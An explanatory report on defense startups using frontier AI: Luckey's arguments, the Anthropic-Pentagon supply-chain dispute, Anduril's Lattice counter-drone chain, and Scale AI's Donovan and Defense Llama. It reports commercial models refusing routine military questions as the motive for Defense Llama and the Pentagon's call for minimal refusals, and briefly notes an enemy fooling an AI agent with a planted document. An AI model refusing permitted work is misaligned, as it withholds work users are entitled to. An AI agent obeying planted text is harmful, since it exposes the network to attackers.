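# Anduril, Scale AI and other defense startups on using frontier AI models in war

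## Who are Anduril and Scale AI, and how does Palmer Luckey defend AI weapons?

Anduril Industries and Scale AI are American technology companies that sell artificial intelligence to the US military. Both developed with venture capital and software industry practices, unlike the older contractors that build most American ships, aircraft and missiles. In recent years, defense startups have begun putting commercial AI models, similar to those office workers and programmers use, into systems for air defense, intelligence and war planning. People disagree about whether the models are good enough for this work and who should decide what the military may do with them. Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, is one of the most outspoken defenders of AI in weapons.

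### The two firms

Luckey founded Anduril in 2017 with the venture investor Trae Stephens and several others. He was already well known for Oculus VR, a virtual-reality headset company that Facebook bought in 2014. Stephens was an associate of the investor Peter Thiel. Fortune (2024) traced Thiel's influence on the first Trump administration through several of his associates. Anduril makes drones, uncrewed submarines, sensors and other hardware, and Lattice, the software that connects them. Brian Schimpf is the chief executive, though some press pieces give Luckey that title because he speaks for the company so often. By March 2019 Anduril had a contract under Project Maven, the Pentagon's effort to bring private-sector AI into the armed forces, according to The Intercept's *Defense Tech Startup Founded by Trump’s Most Prominent Silicon Valley Supporters* (2019).

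Alexandr Wang and Lucy Guo founded Scale AI in 2016 to supply labeled data to AI developers, who used it to train their models. Scale's workers drew boxes around cars and pedestrians in images, and later rated chatbots' answers. Thiel backed Scale too. In June 2025 Meta bought nearly half of the company, Wang left to run AI work at Meta, and Jason Droege took over as chief executive. Scale's main military products are Donovan, a platform for running language models on government data, and the planning project Thunderforge.

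### Two kinds of AI, and three kinds of actor

The term "AI weapon" covers very different kinds of software. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, usually a large language model (LLM) that a lab such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic sells. An LLM learns from vast amounts of text and responds to a prompt with text, code or commands to other software. The same model can summarize an intelligence report, draft an order and write a database query without being retrained for each task.

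Software that recognizes a tank in a video feed is built for that one task. Engineers train it on labeled images, and for each new frame it returns the position of each object, a label such as "truck" and a confidence score. Someone has to choose the score above which the system treats a label as true. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed targets. The program that steers a drone around obstacles is just as specialized. Software like this can be small enough to run on a chip inside the aircraft, which matters when an enemy is jamming the radio link, and engineers can count its errors on images with known answers. A frontier model usually needs a data center, takes longer to respond, and can produce an unlimited variety of outputs, so a test covers only a small part of what it might do. Luckey is mostly talking about specialized software when he describes weapons that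 tell one vehicle from another, so a chatbot's improvement is weak evidence of whether a weapon's seeker can recognize a school bus.

People in this debate also tend to conflate the lab that trains a model, the firm that builds it into a product and the military that uses the product, though each controls different things. The lab sets contract terms and uses training to shape what the model will refuse. The product firm decides which data the model sees, which tools it can operate and which steps a person must approve. Commanders choose the targets and the rules for using force. Anduril and Scale are mainly product firms, though Scale has also sold training data to the labs.

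These roles can fit together awkwardly, as they did in January 2026. The US military was using Anthropic's model Claude through Palantir, a data-analysis company whose Maven Smart System serves American commanders. After US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, Anthropic raised concerns with Palantir about Claude's part in the operation, according to press reports that Anthropic filed in court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Pentagon officials took the inquiry as a sign that Anthropic might one day switch off its software, while Anthropic suggested that they had misunderstood the inquiry.

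### Luckey's arguments

Luckey's most quoted argument is about whether weapons can tell combatants from civilians. Answering questions after his TED talk in April 2025, he granted that intelligent weapons are "a scary idea" but said that a weapon with no intelligence is scarier. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Anduril founder Palmer Lucky* quotes his example that there is "no moral high ground to making a land mine" that cannot tell a school bus full of children from Russian armor.

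Luckey's comparison with an ordinary mine is hard to fault. In an invented example, 200 civilian vehicles and one armored vehicle each drive over a mine, and ordinary mines hit all 201. If the mines had a classifier that recognized armor 95% of the time and mistook a civilian vehicle for armor 1% of the time, they would probably hit the armored vehicle and would hit two civilian ones on average. Civilian losses would fall a hundredfold, but most of the vehicles destroyed would still be civilian. A soldier with binoculars and a firing switch might do better or worse. The ethical conclusion therefore depends on what the smart weapon replaces and on its error rate in real combat, with smoke, damage and an enemy trying to fool the sensor. Luckey is very likely right if it replaces an ordinary mine, but he has more to prove if it replaces a person who was looking at the target. Another option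 is to use no mine at all, which most of the world's states chose for antipersonnel mines in the Ottawa treaty of 1997.

Outsiders have trouble learning how often AI weapons make errors. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, found that the Pentagon had sharply curtailed its department-wide efforts to test major weapons and assess the risk of civilian harm. Its analysts concluded that it has become harder to be sure AI-augmented systems will work as promised. Luckey responds to the fear of error by pointing out that existing weapons also kill the wrong people. That is a fair reply to anyone who demands perfection, but it gives a buyer no way of knowing whether a particular new weapon is better than the old one.

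In June, *Quote of the day by Anduril CEO Palmer Luckey* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) featured his broader claim that there is "no moral high ground in using inferior technology". Whether that is true depends on what "inferior" means. If it means "kills more people who should not die", few would disagree. But a weapon can also be superior because it is faster, cheaper or harder to jam, and none of that makes it more ethical. Some opponents also reject the idea that only outcomes count. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, calls autonomous weapons "morally repugnant", and someone who shares that view could accept all of Luckey's accuracy claims and still object to a machine choosing whom to kill.

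A more practical worry is responsibility. If an autonomous munition destroyed an ambulance, several people might have played a part. An operator launched it into an area that a commander had approved, a company wrote the targeting software, and perhaps an AI lab's language model had summarized the intelligence. Each may have acted reasonably. To convict someone, a court usually has to find intent or recklessness, and a commander who relied on a system that had passed its tests may have shown neither. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Luckey insists that governments should control weapons, which is part of an answer, since the state that fields the munition is responsible for it. But that is more useful for deciding who owes the victims compensation than for deciding who was at fault. Human error leaves responsibility gaps too, and a machine that records its sensor data may make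 an investigation easier, depending on who gets to see the records.

The larger theme of Luckey's TED talk was that intelligent weapons could prevent a catastrophe by deterring the great powers from going to war at all. For this to work, a rival has to believe that the weapons exist in quantity, that they function and that their owner would use them. The owner also has to stay as reluctant to fight as before, which critics doubt. A president who can send drones instead of soldiers risks fewer deaths at home, so force becomes easier to choose. This objection isn't decisive, because it also applies to body armor and cruise missiles, which few people want to give up. But it does mean that the net effect on war depends on both how many attacks the weapons deter and how many more their owner launches, and Luckey accounts only for the first in his argument.

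"We should be the world gun store," Luckey told a Wall Street Journal podcast in March 2025, as quoted by the Daily Dot, contrasting this with the role of world police. Under this approach, America would arm its allies and do less of the fighting itself. This would ease the worry about American presidents, but the same worry would then apply to every country that buys the weapons.

According to an opinion piece at Common Dreams, Luckey has also long complained that the Pentagon favors its traditional contractors over the technology it would need to overpower China and Russia in a future war, and has insisted that only the commercial technology industry can supply it. This draws on a common argument in the industry that rivals will build these weapons whatever America does, so restraint would only leave America weaker. The argument seems strongest for defensive systems, since a country whose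 enemies have drone swarms needs some way to stop them. It is weaker as a reason to drop every limit, because rivals do sometimes accept limits together. The United States, Russia and China have all joined the 1995 protocol that bans blinding laser weapons, which any of them could build. The argument is also in some tension with the one about deterrence, because if China matches each American weapon, the advantage that was supposed to deter it shrinks despite the spending on both sides.

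Luckey has a commercial interest in defending AI weapons, and the older contractors he criticizes have commercial interests too. This doesn't make his arguments wrong. It matters most when a claim rests on evidence that the seller holds, such as how well a targeting system performs in the field. It is sensible to ask for independent tests of those claims.

### The Anthropic dispute

Luckey's remaining argument, made in an interview with the New York Post in early March 2026, is that decisions about military AI belong "in the hands of the people", meaning their elected government. He said a defense company that goes beyond the law in choosing whom to work with is asking for a "corporatocracy", with "corporate executives having de facto control over U.S. foreign policy". Angelo (2026), in *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong*, reported the remarks as part of an ongoing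 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which is the best available test of his argument.

Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into the department's AI contracts. On February 24, he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept the new wording. Anthropic refused on February 26, and Amodei said it could not agree "in good conscience". On March 3, Hegseth formally found that Claude presented a supply chain risk, a label that Angelo notes is usually for companies from adversary countries, such as Huawei. Three days later, the department's chief information officer gave its offices up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

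The Pentagon's case was about reliability as well as principle, since a commander cannot plan around software whose maker might object halfway through an operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, pointed to Anthropic's refusal, its ability to change the model's guardrails and weights (the numbers that fix the model's behavior), and the questions about the Venezuela operation. Anthropic answered that it has no back door or remote kill switch, and claimed that the government was punishing it for its views on AI safety.

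Going by the dates of Fortune's coverage, Anthropic sued on March 9 and a judge blocked the label on March 26. The Pentagon had used two statutes, so the litigation split in two. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, set aside one designation and wrote that officials had wanted to "make a public example out of Anthropic". On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported. The law before the appeals court defines risk more broadly, and the majority read it to require no bad motive because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress never meant to reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Bot Mutiny quotes her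 warning that any replacement for Anthropic would face the same threat if it refused the government's terms.

Anthropic asked the court on October 13 to reconsider. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for turning down Pentagon demands. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

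Michael told reporters on September 10 that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its work on classified systems off Anthropic's models and would move the rest by the end of the month. The Palantir work had switched months earlier. OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI had agreed to supply the Pentagon, and Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him on the Pentagon's earlier mistake of being "solely reliant on one model".

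Luckey's fear that executives could veto policy had some basis while the Pentagon depended on a single lab, but the veto turned out to be weak. When Anthropic refused, two competitors stepped in, and most of the classified work had moved within about six months. Google's departure from Project Maven in 2018, which Luckey cites as the earlier warning, had much the same result, and Anduril was among the firms that took up Maven work afterwards. Having a second supplier seems to protect the government from corporate vetoes at least as well as a duty to obey would.

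The Pentagon also demanded something different from what Luckey defended in the interview. He spoke of letting the government tell him to whom he can and cannot sell, which is how arms exports already work. Anthropic was willing to sell to the Pentagon, but its contract excluded two uses. Hegseth, an appointed official, imposed "any lawful use" by directive, without a vote in Congress. One can believe that elected governments should have the last word on weapons and still think that a supplier may refuse, provided the government is free to buy elsewhere. The strongest argument on Luckey's side is that if every lab wrote its own rules of war, commanders would work under a patchwork of private restrictions that no voter chose and that could change with each new version of a model. Legislation on autonomous weapons and surveillance would address both that worry and Anthropic's.

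### Project Meridian

Luckey now has a formal part in the decisions he wants to leave to government. On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced Project Meridian, a 120-day study of the weapons and technologies that American forces will need, with Luckey, Musk and the former House speaker Newt Gingrich as co-directors. According to Stanciuc's *Project Meridian* (2026), the study covers artificial intelligence, autonomy, robotics, directed energy and biotechnology, and will propose ways to start developing, testing and fielding what it recommends. The co-directors will deliver a public report and a classified annex by January 28, 2027. Hegseth said the project is not about new strategies or policies.

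But it is about what to buy, and two of the three directors run or founded companies that sell it. McQue and Bowman (2026), in *Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey's new Pentagon roles raise ethics worries*, pointed out within a week that Anduril and Musk's SpaceX could both gain from the recommendations. Turse (2026), in *Pete Hegseth’s Military of the Future*, likewise accused Hegseth of inviting conflicts of interest. Luckey's public advice shows how the problem could arise without any bad faith. Terrill (2026), in *Anduril’s Palmer Luckey envisions missiles made in car factories, underground battles*, reported an interview from days before the announcement in which Luckey told the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics that the military needs unified command and control: "You need to have every sensor be a sensor for every effector." An effector is a weapon or anything else that acts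 on a target. Luckey may well be right, and plenty of officers agree with him, but he is also describing what Anduril's Lattice is for.

By early November watchdog groups had sued, arguing that Meridian is an advisory committee under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which is meant to keep such bodies open and balanced. They say Hegseth broke the law by giving no public notice, failing to consult the General Services Administration and choosing members with a stake in the outcome. *Pentagon Pete's New Project Slammed as Brazen Self-Dealing* (Forster, 2026) reports that the groups cite roughly $8 billion in defense contracts for SpaceX and around $25 billion for Anduril. In Common Dreams' *Lawsuit Targets Secretive Musk-Led Pentagon Panel Over 'Enormous Potential Conflicts of Interest'* (2026), one critic objects that the government should not outsource its vision of future war to people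 who "stand to profit from it". The people who know most about autonomous weapons often work for the companies that make them, and a study without them might be worse. The law usually addresses this by seating them beside members with no financial stake. The plaintiffs say that Gingrich, a close ally of President Trump, does not provide that balance. The Pentagon did not immediately respond to Forster's request for comment.

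## How does Anduril's Lattice work, and what was OpenAI meant to add to it?

Lattice is Anduril's software for connecting sensors to weapons. The US military uses it for several jobs, including counter-drone defense, which is the one OpenAI was meant to help with. A counter-drone system needs sensors to find a hostile drone and interceptors or jammers to stop it, and Lattice connects the two.

### From radar return to interceptor

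Anduril has publicly described the order of Lattice's steps but has disclosed little about the algorithms. A typical account is a company press release, Seapower's *Anduril Tracks Underwater Threats at US Navy Lanternfish Exercise* (2026), in which a sonar picks up a rogue underwater vehicle. An Anduril device on the seabed passes the track to Lattice, and seconds later a Navy operator sees it on a screen and can act. Tracking a drone in the air would involve much the same sequence, and engineers have standard methods for each step.

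Suppose a small drone carrying explosives flies toward an air base. A radar reports a position every second or so, with some error. A radio receiver may pick up the drone's control signal, and a camera may show a speck. The software then has several reports and no proof that they concern the same object.

Tracking software deals with this by estimating each known object's position and velocity, predicting where the object will be when the next report arrives, and assigning the report to that object's track if the two positions are close enough. It then averages the sensors' readings, giving more weight to the precise ones. If one radar puts the drone at an altitude of 120 metres with a typical error of 20 metres, and another puts it at 100 metres with an error of 10, the usual method gives the second reading four times as much weight and arrives at 104 metres, with an error of about 9. Averaging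 only helps if both radars have detected the same drone. When two drones cross paths, the software can swap their tracks. It can also open two tracks for one drone, and adding sensors sometimes makes this more likely.

A camera then turns toward the track, and specialized vision software classifies the object as a "bird" or "quadcopter". A hobbyist and a smuggler may fly the same model, so the system also needs flight plans, transponder signals or a list of friendly drones to determine whose drone it is.

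Ranking can be as simple as dividing distance by closing speed. A drone 2 kilometres away closing at 40 metres a second arrives in 50 seconds, while one 1 kilometre away closing at 10 metres a second takes 100, so the farther drone is more urgent. The software then matches threats to systems that can stop them. TURDEF's *Anduril Announces Partnership with OpenAI* lists Anduril's own options, including the Roadrunner-M loitering munition, the Anvil quadcopter, which rams its targets, and the Pulsar jammers. A jammer may stop several drones at once but does little to one that follows a stored route without radio or satellite navigation. An interceptor can hit that drone, but it needs time to get there and drops wreckage on whatever is below. Choosing between them mostly takes geometry and conventional optimization.

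A person then either approves each engagement (a human "in the loop") or supervises and can intervene (a human "on the loop"). After launch, the interceptor steers itself toward the target because the last seconds go too fast for anyone to fly it by hand.

None of these steps needs a large language model (LLM), and for most of them an LLM would be too slow and too hard to test. An LLM is useful when the input is text, such as a notice that a police helicopter will cross the base at noon, an intelligence report about a new type of drone, or an operator's question about why the system ranked one track first. An operator with a dozen tracks on the screen might well want an LLM to read all this and put two sentences beside each track.

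### The OpenAI partnership

On December 4, 2024, Anduril and OpenAI announced a "strategic partnership" focused on counter-drone systems. The press release, preserved by ASDNews as *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership*, says the companies would "explore" how advanced models could quickly synthesize urgent data, reduce operators' workload and improve their awareness of what is happening. OpenAI's models would train on Anduril's library of data on drone threats and counter-drone operations.

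The release gave no price, delivery date or product name, and it didn't specify what the model would do. Training on Anduril's library could mean teaching a model to recognize drones in images, which would make it part of the classification step, or to summarize an engagement for a tired operator. A recognition mistake could lead fairly directly to a wrong shot. The stated aims fit summarizing better, but the release also mentions improving the ability to "detect, assess and respond", which covers every step from detection to response.

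The Anduril deal would have broken OpenAI's rules a year earlier. OpenAI originally prohibited military use of its technology and changed the policy in 2024, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). The revised policy, introduced in January 2024, still barred customers from using the models to develop weapons or hurt people. An OpenAI spokesperson said the Anduril work complied because it concerned defense against uncrewed aerial threats, according to NextGen Defense, which also noted that a drone attack on a US base in Jordan had killed three American soldiers in January 2024.

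This is a better argument than OpenAI could make for most military work. Shooting down an explosive drone saves lives and need not kill anyone. But the limit restricts what the software is used against, and software that helps an operator assess a drone could probably help assess a crewed aircraft too. The press release lists "legacy manned platforms" among the aerial threats that American forces face. The Washington Post reported that some OpenAI employees raised the same worry internally that week, and that executives replied that the work was limited to defensive systems. "Defensive" describes how the buyer intends to use the system. OpenAI can require defensive use in a contract but would have trouble checking it from outside.

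OpenAI has since gone further into military work. It says its February 2026 agreement to put models on the Pentagon's classified network rules out using them to direct autonomous weapons. Bloomberg observed that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had publicly promised "human responsibility for the use of force", which is close to what Pentagon policy already required and weaker than Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon also asked OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates", according to records that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit and described in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026).

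As of early December 2026, no fielded product or test result from OpenAI's partnership with Anduril appears to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's models made Lattice better at stopping drones. The work may be classified, it may have lapsed, or the companies may have merged it into other work.

One publicly known use of AI agents in counter-drone work is to inform procurement rather than decisions to fire. Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Army-led body that coordinates American drone defense, puts test data on counter-drone products into a repository that officials can query in plain English. Its director, Brig. Gen. Matt Ross, gave the example of asking for every radar tested in the past ten years that costs no more than $15,000 and can sense small drones at one to four kilometres, ranked by performance. Vincent (2026), in *How AI agents are informing JIATF-401’s procurement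 plans after Falcon Peak*, quotes his caution that the tool is "only as good as the data that goes into it". A minute's wait for an answer endangers nobody, and a buyer can check the answer before spending anything.

### A fifty-second budget

Air defense tolerates less delay. For example, if a drone flies straight at a base at 40 metres a second and the defenders detect it 2 kilometres away, which is within range of the cheap radar in Ross's example, they have 50 seconds before it arrives. The drone gets 40 metres closer with each second of model delay.

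They have less time than that to decide. Suppose they want to hit the drone at least 500 metres out. The drone reaches that point after 37.5 seconds, and an interceptor averaging 60 metres a second needs a little over 8 seconds to get there, so they have to launch by about the 29th second. If tracking and classification take 10 seconds, about 19 remain for ranking, a proposed response and the human decision. A language model that takes 6 seconds to write its assessment uses nearly a third of that remaining time, and the drone flies 240 metres closer while it writes.

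Waiting six seconds for the assessment could still be worthwhile if it stops someone from shooting down a police drone. With four drones, though, a single model assessing them one at a time would need 24 seconds and miss the deadline. Running four copies of the model would fix the computing problem, but the operator would still have four assessments to read. Detecting the drone at 4 kilometres would give the operator 50 more seconds to decide, so a better radar may help more here than a faster model.

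Altman said OpenAI's tools would run "only" on cloud networks in classified settings, not on edge servers, the computers close to the fighting. That condition is part of the Pentagon agreement and may not apply to the Anduril work. If it did, a base would depend on a data link that an enemy could jam. A sensible design would let the tracker and the operator carry on without waiting for the model, and show its output if it arrives in time.

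### Voice commands for drone swarms

OpenAI's clearest reported role near a weapon did not involve Anduril. In early 2026 the Pentagon ran a $100 million prize challenge for software that lets a commander direct a swarm of drones by voice. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reported that two of the selected companies had OpenAI as a partner. Unnamed people familiar with the matter said OpenAI's technology would only translate a commander's spoken orders into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or hold targeting authority.

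DroneDJ (2026) describes this as the "mission control" part of a bid led by the vehicle-software company Applied Intuition. A less authoritative account, Value the Markets' *OpenAI Ventures into Military Tech with Drone Control Challenge*, adds that OpenAI made no formal bid and supplied only open-source versions of its technology. If that is right, the arrangement would reduce delay, because a contractor can run an open-source model on its own machines near the drones. OpenAI would also be unable to monitor how people use the model or switch it off.

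Several defense officials told Bloomberg that generative AI should go no further than translation, The Decoder reports. Translation is narrower than control, but mistakes in it still matter. If a commander says "cover the bridge until the convoy is across", the model has to turn that into an area, an altitude and a condition for stopping. If it picks the wrong bridge, every drone that receives the order will follow it and cover the wrong one. The obvious safeguard is to show the interpreted order on a map and have the commander confirm it, which takes a few more seconds.

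The other labs did not all set the same limits. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reports that Anthropic submitted a proposal to the Pentagon's drone swarm contest while it was arguing with the Pentagon over its red lines. Google's entry advanced, but the company withdrew on February 11 after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026).

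### What the Army has bought

Lattice has done very well with military buyers, regardless of what came of the OpenAI work. In October 2025 the Army and the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, picked Anduril in a competition for counter-drone fire control, the software that works out how to hit a target and directs the weapon. *Army, DIU Select Anduril to Advance Next-Generation Counter-UAS Fire Control Capabilities* (Ames, 2025) quotes the Army's product manager as saying that the contest tested the entries rigorously in a realistic setting. The Army's announcement included no scores, so readers can't tell from it how far ahead of its rivals Anduril finished or how many drones got through.

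In March 2026 the Army gave Anduril a ten-year enterprise contract worth up to $20 billion. Task Force 401 used it to order $87 million of Lattice as a counter-drone command-and-control system. In September, US Northern Command built Falcon Peak 26.2, a counter-drone exercise in the Arizona desert, around Lattice. At least 20 vendors had to feed their sensor data, radar tracks and targeting data into it, and each had 15 to 30 chances to attempt an intercept, according to *What’s unique about Northcom’s Falcon Peak 26.2 counter-drone exercise* (Vincent, 2026). The test organization had its own copy of Lattice for this exercise, whereas in earlier tests the customer usually brought one.

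A common system would let a base swap one company's radar for another's without rewriting software. It also puts Anduril, which sells sensors and interceptors, in charge of the connection that its competitors must use. Falcon Peak was a limited test of Lattice itself, because the exercise mainly compared the equipment that vendors plugged in.

Lattice's largest role is in Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), the Army's effort to get its radios, drones, artillery and planning software to exchange data. Anduril built a prototype with the 4th Infantry Division, and Lockheed Martin built another with the 25th. In June 2026 the Army chose Lattice as the common data layer for both, and Lockheed will help install Lattice, according to DefenseScoop's *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline* (2026).

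### The security memo

Nine months before that decision, in a memo dated September 5, 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology officer responsible for authorizing the Anduril team's prototype, called it a "very high risk". "We cannot control who sees what," the memo said, as quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025). Any authorized user could reach all applications and data regardless of clearance, and the system kept no log of what users did. One outside application had 25 serious code vulnerabilities, and three more each had over 200 vulnerabilities that still needed assessment.

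Anduril answered that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that the company had already dealt with the problems in the normal course of development. Palantir, a partner on the prototype, said no one had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Chiulli's supervisor said the assessment had helped the Army sort and reduce the weaknesses. These responses are plausible for an early prototype, and such reviews are meant to find flaws before fielding. But Anduril had boasted that the system was working in a battlefield test eight weeks after the contract award, and the memo shows that a system can work in a demonstration and still have security weaknesses.

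The platform came from several companies, so not all of the flaws were Lattice's, and none concerned a frontier model's accuracy. But they would matter a good deal if someone added a frontier model to the platform. An AI agent, a model that uses tools to carry out several steps toward a goal, usually has a user's permissions. If every user can read everything on the network and nobody keeps a log, an enemy who fooled the agent with a planted document could gain access to all of it, and investigators would struggle to reconstruct what happened.

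By the summer of 2026 security had become more systematic. NGC2 combined more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, and officials told reporters at Fort Irwin, California, that each one goes through code scans and a risk assessment. In recent testing, monitoring tools had automatically quarantined an application that behaved oddly. According to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026), some soldiers in the exercise temporarily lost access to parts of the platform when connections failed, and others kept whiteboard maps because they were still learning to use their tablets. Maj. Gen. Patrick Ellis, who commands the 4th Infantry Division, called the system "ready but not done". DefenseScoop (2026), which spent four days there, found that troops generally liked the live location tracking and some of the AI applications.

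### Failed tests

The most direct evidence against Lattice comes from a Navy exercise in May 2025. The Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats that relied on the software when the boats rejected their inputs and idled, becoming a hazard to other vessels. Crews were towing them in until 9 the next morning. The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) broke the story, and Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* reproduces its account of a follow-up report in which Navy personnel said that company representatives had misguided the military. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Stopping may be the right response for a boat that can't interpret an order, but it is dangerous when many boats stop together in traffic.

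Other failures from the same period are weaker evidence about Lattice. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reports that an interceptor drone crashed in Oregon in August 2025 and started a 22-acre fire, and that Ukrainian troops found Anduril's Ghost reconnaissance drone struggled against Russian jamming of satellite navigation. defence-industry.eu's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* reports that an Altius drone fell out of control from 2.4 kilometres in an Air Force test. The incident monitor of the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, recorded the failures as malfunctions of AI systems in *Anduril's AI-Powered Drones and Weapons Fail in Tests and Combat* (2025). That label is too broad to be very useful, because a drone can crash because of an engine, a wing or a navigation receiver. None of these incidents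 is known to have involved a frontier model.

"We do fail … a lot," Anduril wrote in response, presenting the failures as part of how it develops weapons. Schimpf was more combative, telling Semafor that people look for ways to knock down a company that disrupts an industry. Both replies have some merit, since testing to failure is a good way to build a drone and Anduril's competitors do gain from bad press. But the argument about testing is more convincing for the Oregon fire than for Ukraine, where the customer was already at war.

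### The border towers

Anduril's surveillance towers on the Mexican border have the longest public record of any of its products. They detect and classify people, the same first steps that the counter-drone chain applies to drones. *The U.S. spent billions on border surveillance* (O'Donnell and Guo, 2026), an MIT Technology Review investigation published in September 2026, counted more than 1,050 deaths since 2015 within the advertised range of border surveillance towers. Those towers came from several manufacturers, including Elbit Systems and General Dynamics. More than 110 of the deaths were within range of Anduril's autonomous towers, which date from 2021 onward, according to the summary *MIT Technology Review investigation finds over 1,050 migrant deaths* (2026).

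José Morales Bernal, a migrant, crossed into New Mexico in April 2024 within range of three Anduril towers, but landfill workers noticed him before the Border Patrol did. He died of exposure 360 feet from the nearest tower. Responsibility is harder to assign for the death of Graciela Gómez Hernández near San Diego in September 2025. A General Dynamics tower stood a mile from where searchers found her remains, and an Anduril tower stood 1.4 miles away behind a hill, according to *Investigation Finds Migrant Deaths Occurred Within Range of Border Surveillance Towers* (2026).

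Anduril replied that Customs and Border Protection operates the towers after delivery and that a death nearby does not mean a tower missed anyone. Those points are correct but incomplete, since Border Patrol agents said the algorithms had mistaken groups of people for cattle. The agents also said there were too few of them to answer every alert. Calculating a detection rate would require the number of people who passed each tower and the number it flagged, and neither can be determined from a count of deaths. Customs and Border Protection could check its own records for missing alerts, but it does not formally investigate whether its surveillance should have detected the people who died.

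The towers use specialized vision software, so we can learn almost nothing about OpenAI's models from their errors. A language model could have summarized the alerts for an overworked agent, but it could not have reported Morales if the tower had labeled him a cow, and someone would still have had to drive out to find him.

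## What do Scale AI's Donovan and Thunderforge do, and how have they been tested?

Lattice can run without an LLM, but Scale AI's main military products, Donovan and Thunderforge, depend on one. Neither product controls weapons. Donovan is a platform where analysts and staff officers ask a model about their own documents and build simple AI agents. Thunderforge is a Pentagon prototype that connects agents to military simulations so planners can test a plan before a commander sees it.

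### How Donovan answers a question

Donovan gives an LLM information that isn't in the public text it was trained on, such as last night's patrol report. Users can upload files, link cloud storage or another program, or draw on outside databases such as GDELT, which catalogs events in the world's news. A sample screen on Scale AI's product page, *Donovan*, shows the usual sequence for this kind of software. Documents go into a knowledge base, a search step retrieves passages, a "reranker" filters them, and an LLM writes the answer.

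Suppose an analyst asks which bridges in a district can carry a 60-tonne tank. In a typical system, software has already split every document into short passages and turned each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It turns the question into numbers too, and picks perhaps the 50 passages whose numbers are closest. The reranker, a smaller model, compares each of these with the question and keeps the best five. The LLM receives the five passages, the question and a standing instruction, which in Scale's sample is to act as a military intelligence analyst and "always cite sources". The analyst can then open and check each citation.

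Citations help readers catch invented facts but not missing ones. If the engineers' survey of one bridge comes sixth in the ranking, the model never sees it, and the answer may look complete without it. Another sample screen gives Llama 3.1 70B a "context recall" of 0.79 and a hallucination rate of 0.14, against 0.71 and 0.24 for a smaller version of Google's Gemma, which is faster. Scale doesn't describe any test behind these figures, which may only be illustrative. Taken at face value, a recall of 0.79 would mean about a fifth of the relevant material never reached the model. That could be tolerable in a first search through thousands of reports, but not in a list of bridges for a tank column.

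To build an agent in Donovan, a user writes its instructions, picks a model by weighing cost, speed and expertise, attaches knowledge bases and connects other tools, all without writing code. Scale also supplies ready-made agents that extract addresses from intelligence text, analyze artillery capabilities or draft mission reports. Most of these jobs are narrow enough for a person to check the output. But the no-code builder lets an officer with no experience of testing software give colleagues a new agent. Donovan includes evaluation tools, but someone still has to write test questions with known answers.

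Donovan runs on government clouds for sensitive unclassified data, on classified networks and on air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection. Collins (2025) reported that Scale's September 2025 agreement with the Pentagon covers networks up to Top Secret and Sensitive Compartmented Information. Security officials approve software for these networks because it protects data, so their approval isn't evidence that its answers are right.

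### Defense Llama

Early military users found that commercial models often refused to discuss war. Dan Tadross, a Scale executive and Marine Corps reservist, said in DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* (2024) that an officer in an exercise will "slam the laptop closed" if the model's answer is to seek a diplomatic solution. Scale responded with Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama 3 available only inside Donovan. Scale announced it on November 4, 2024, the same day Meta opened its models to American defense agencies.

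Scale trained the model further on military doctrine, international humanitarian law and Pentagon policy. It then used human feedback to adjust the tone, with many examples based on the intelligence agencies' style guides. In a demonstration for DefenseScoop, Tadross asked which munition would destroy a hardened structure with the least harm to a civilian facility nearby. A commercial model apologized and declined to answer. Defense Llama wrote a long answer that discussed the target's hardness, the distance to civilians and the time available.

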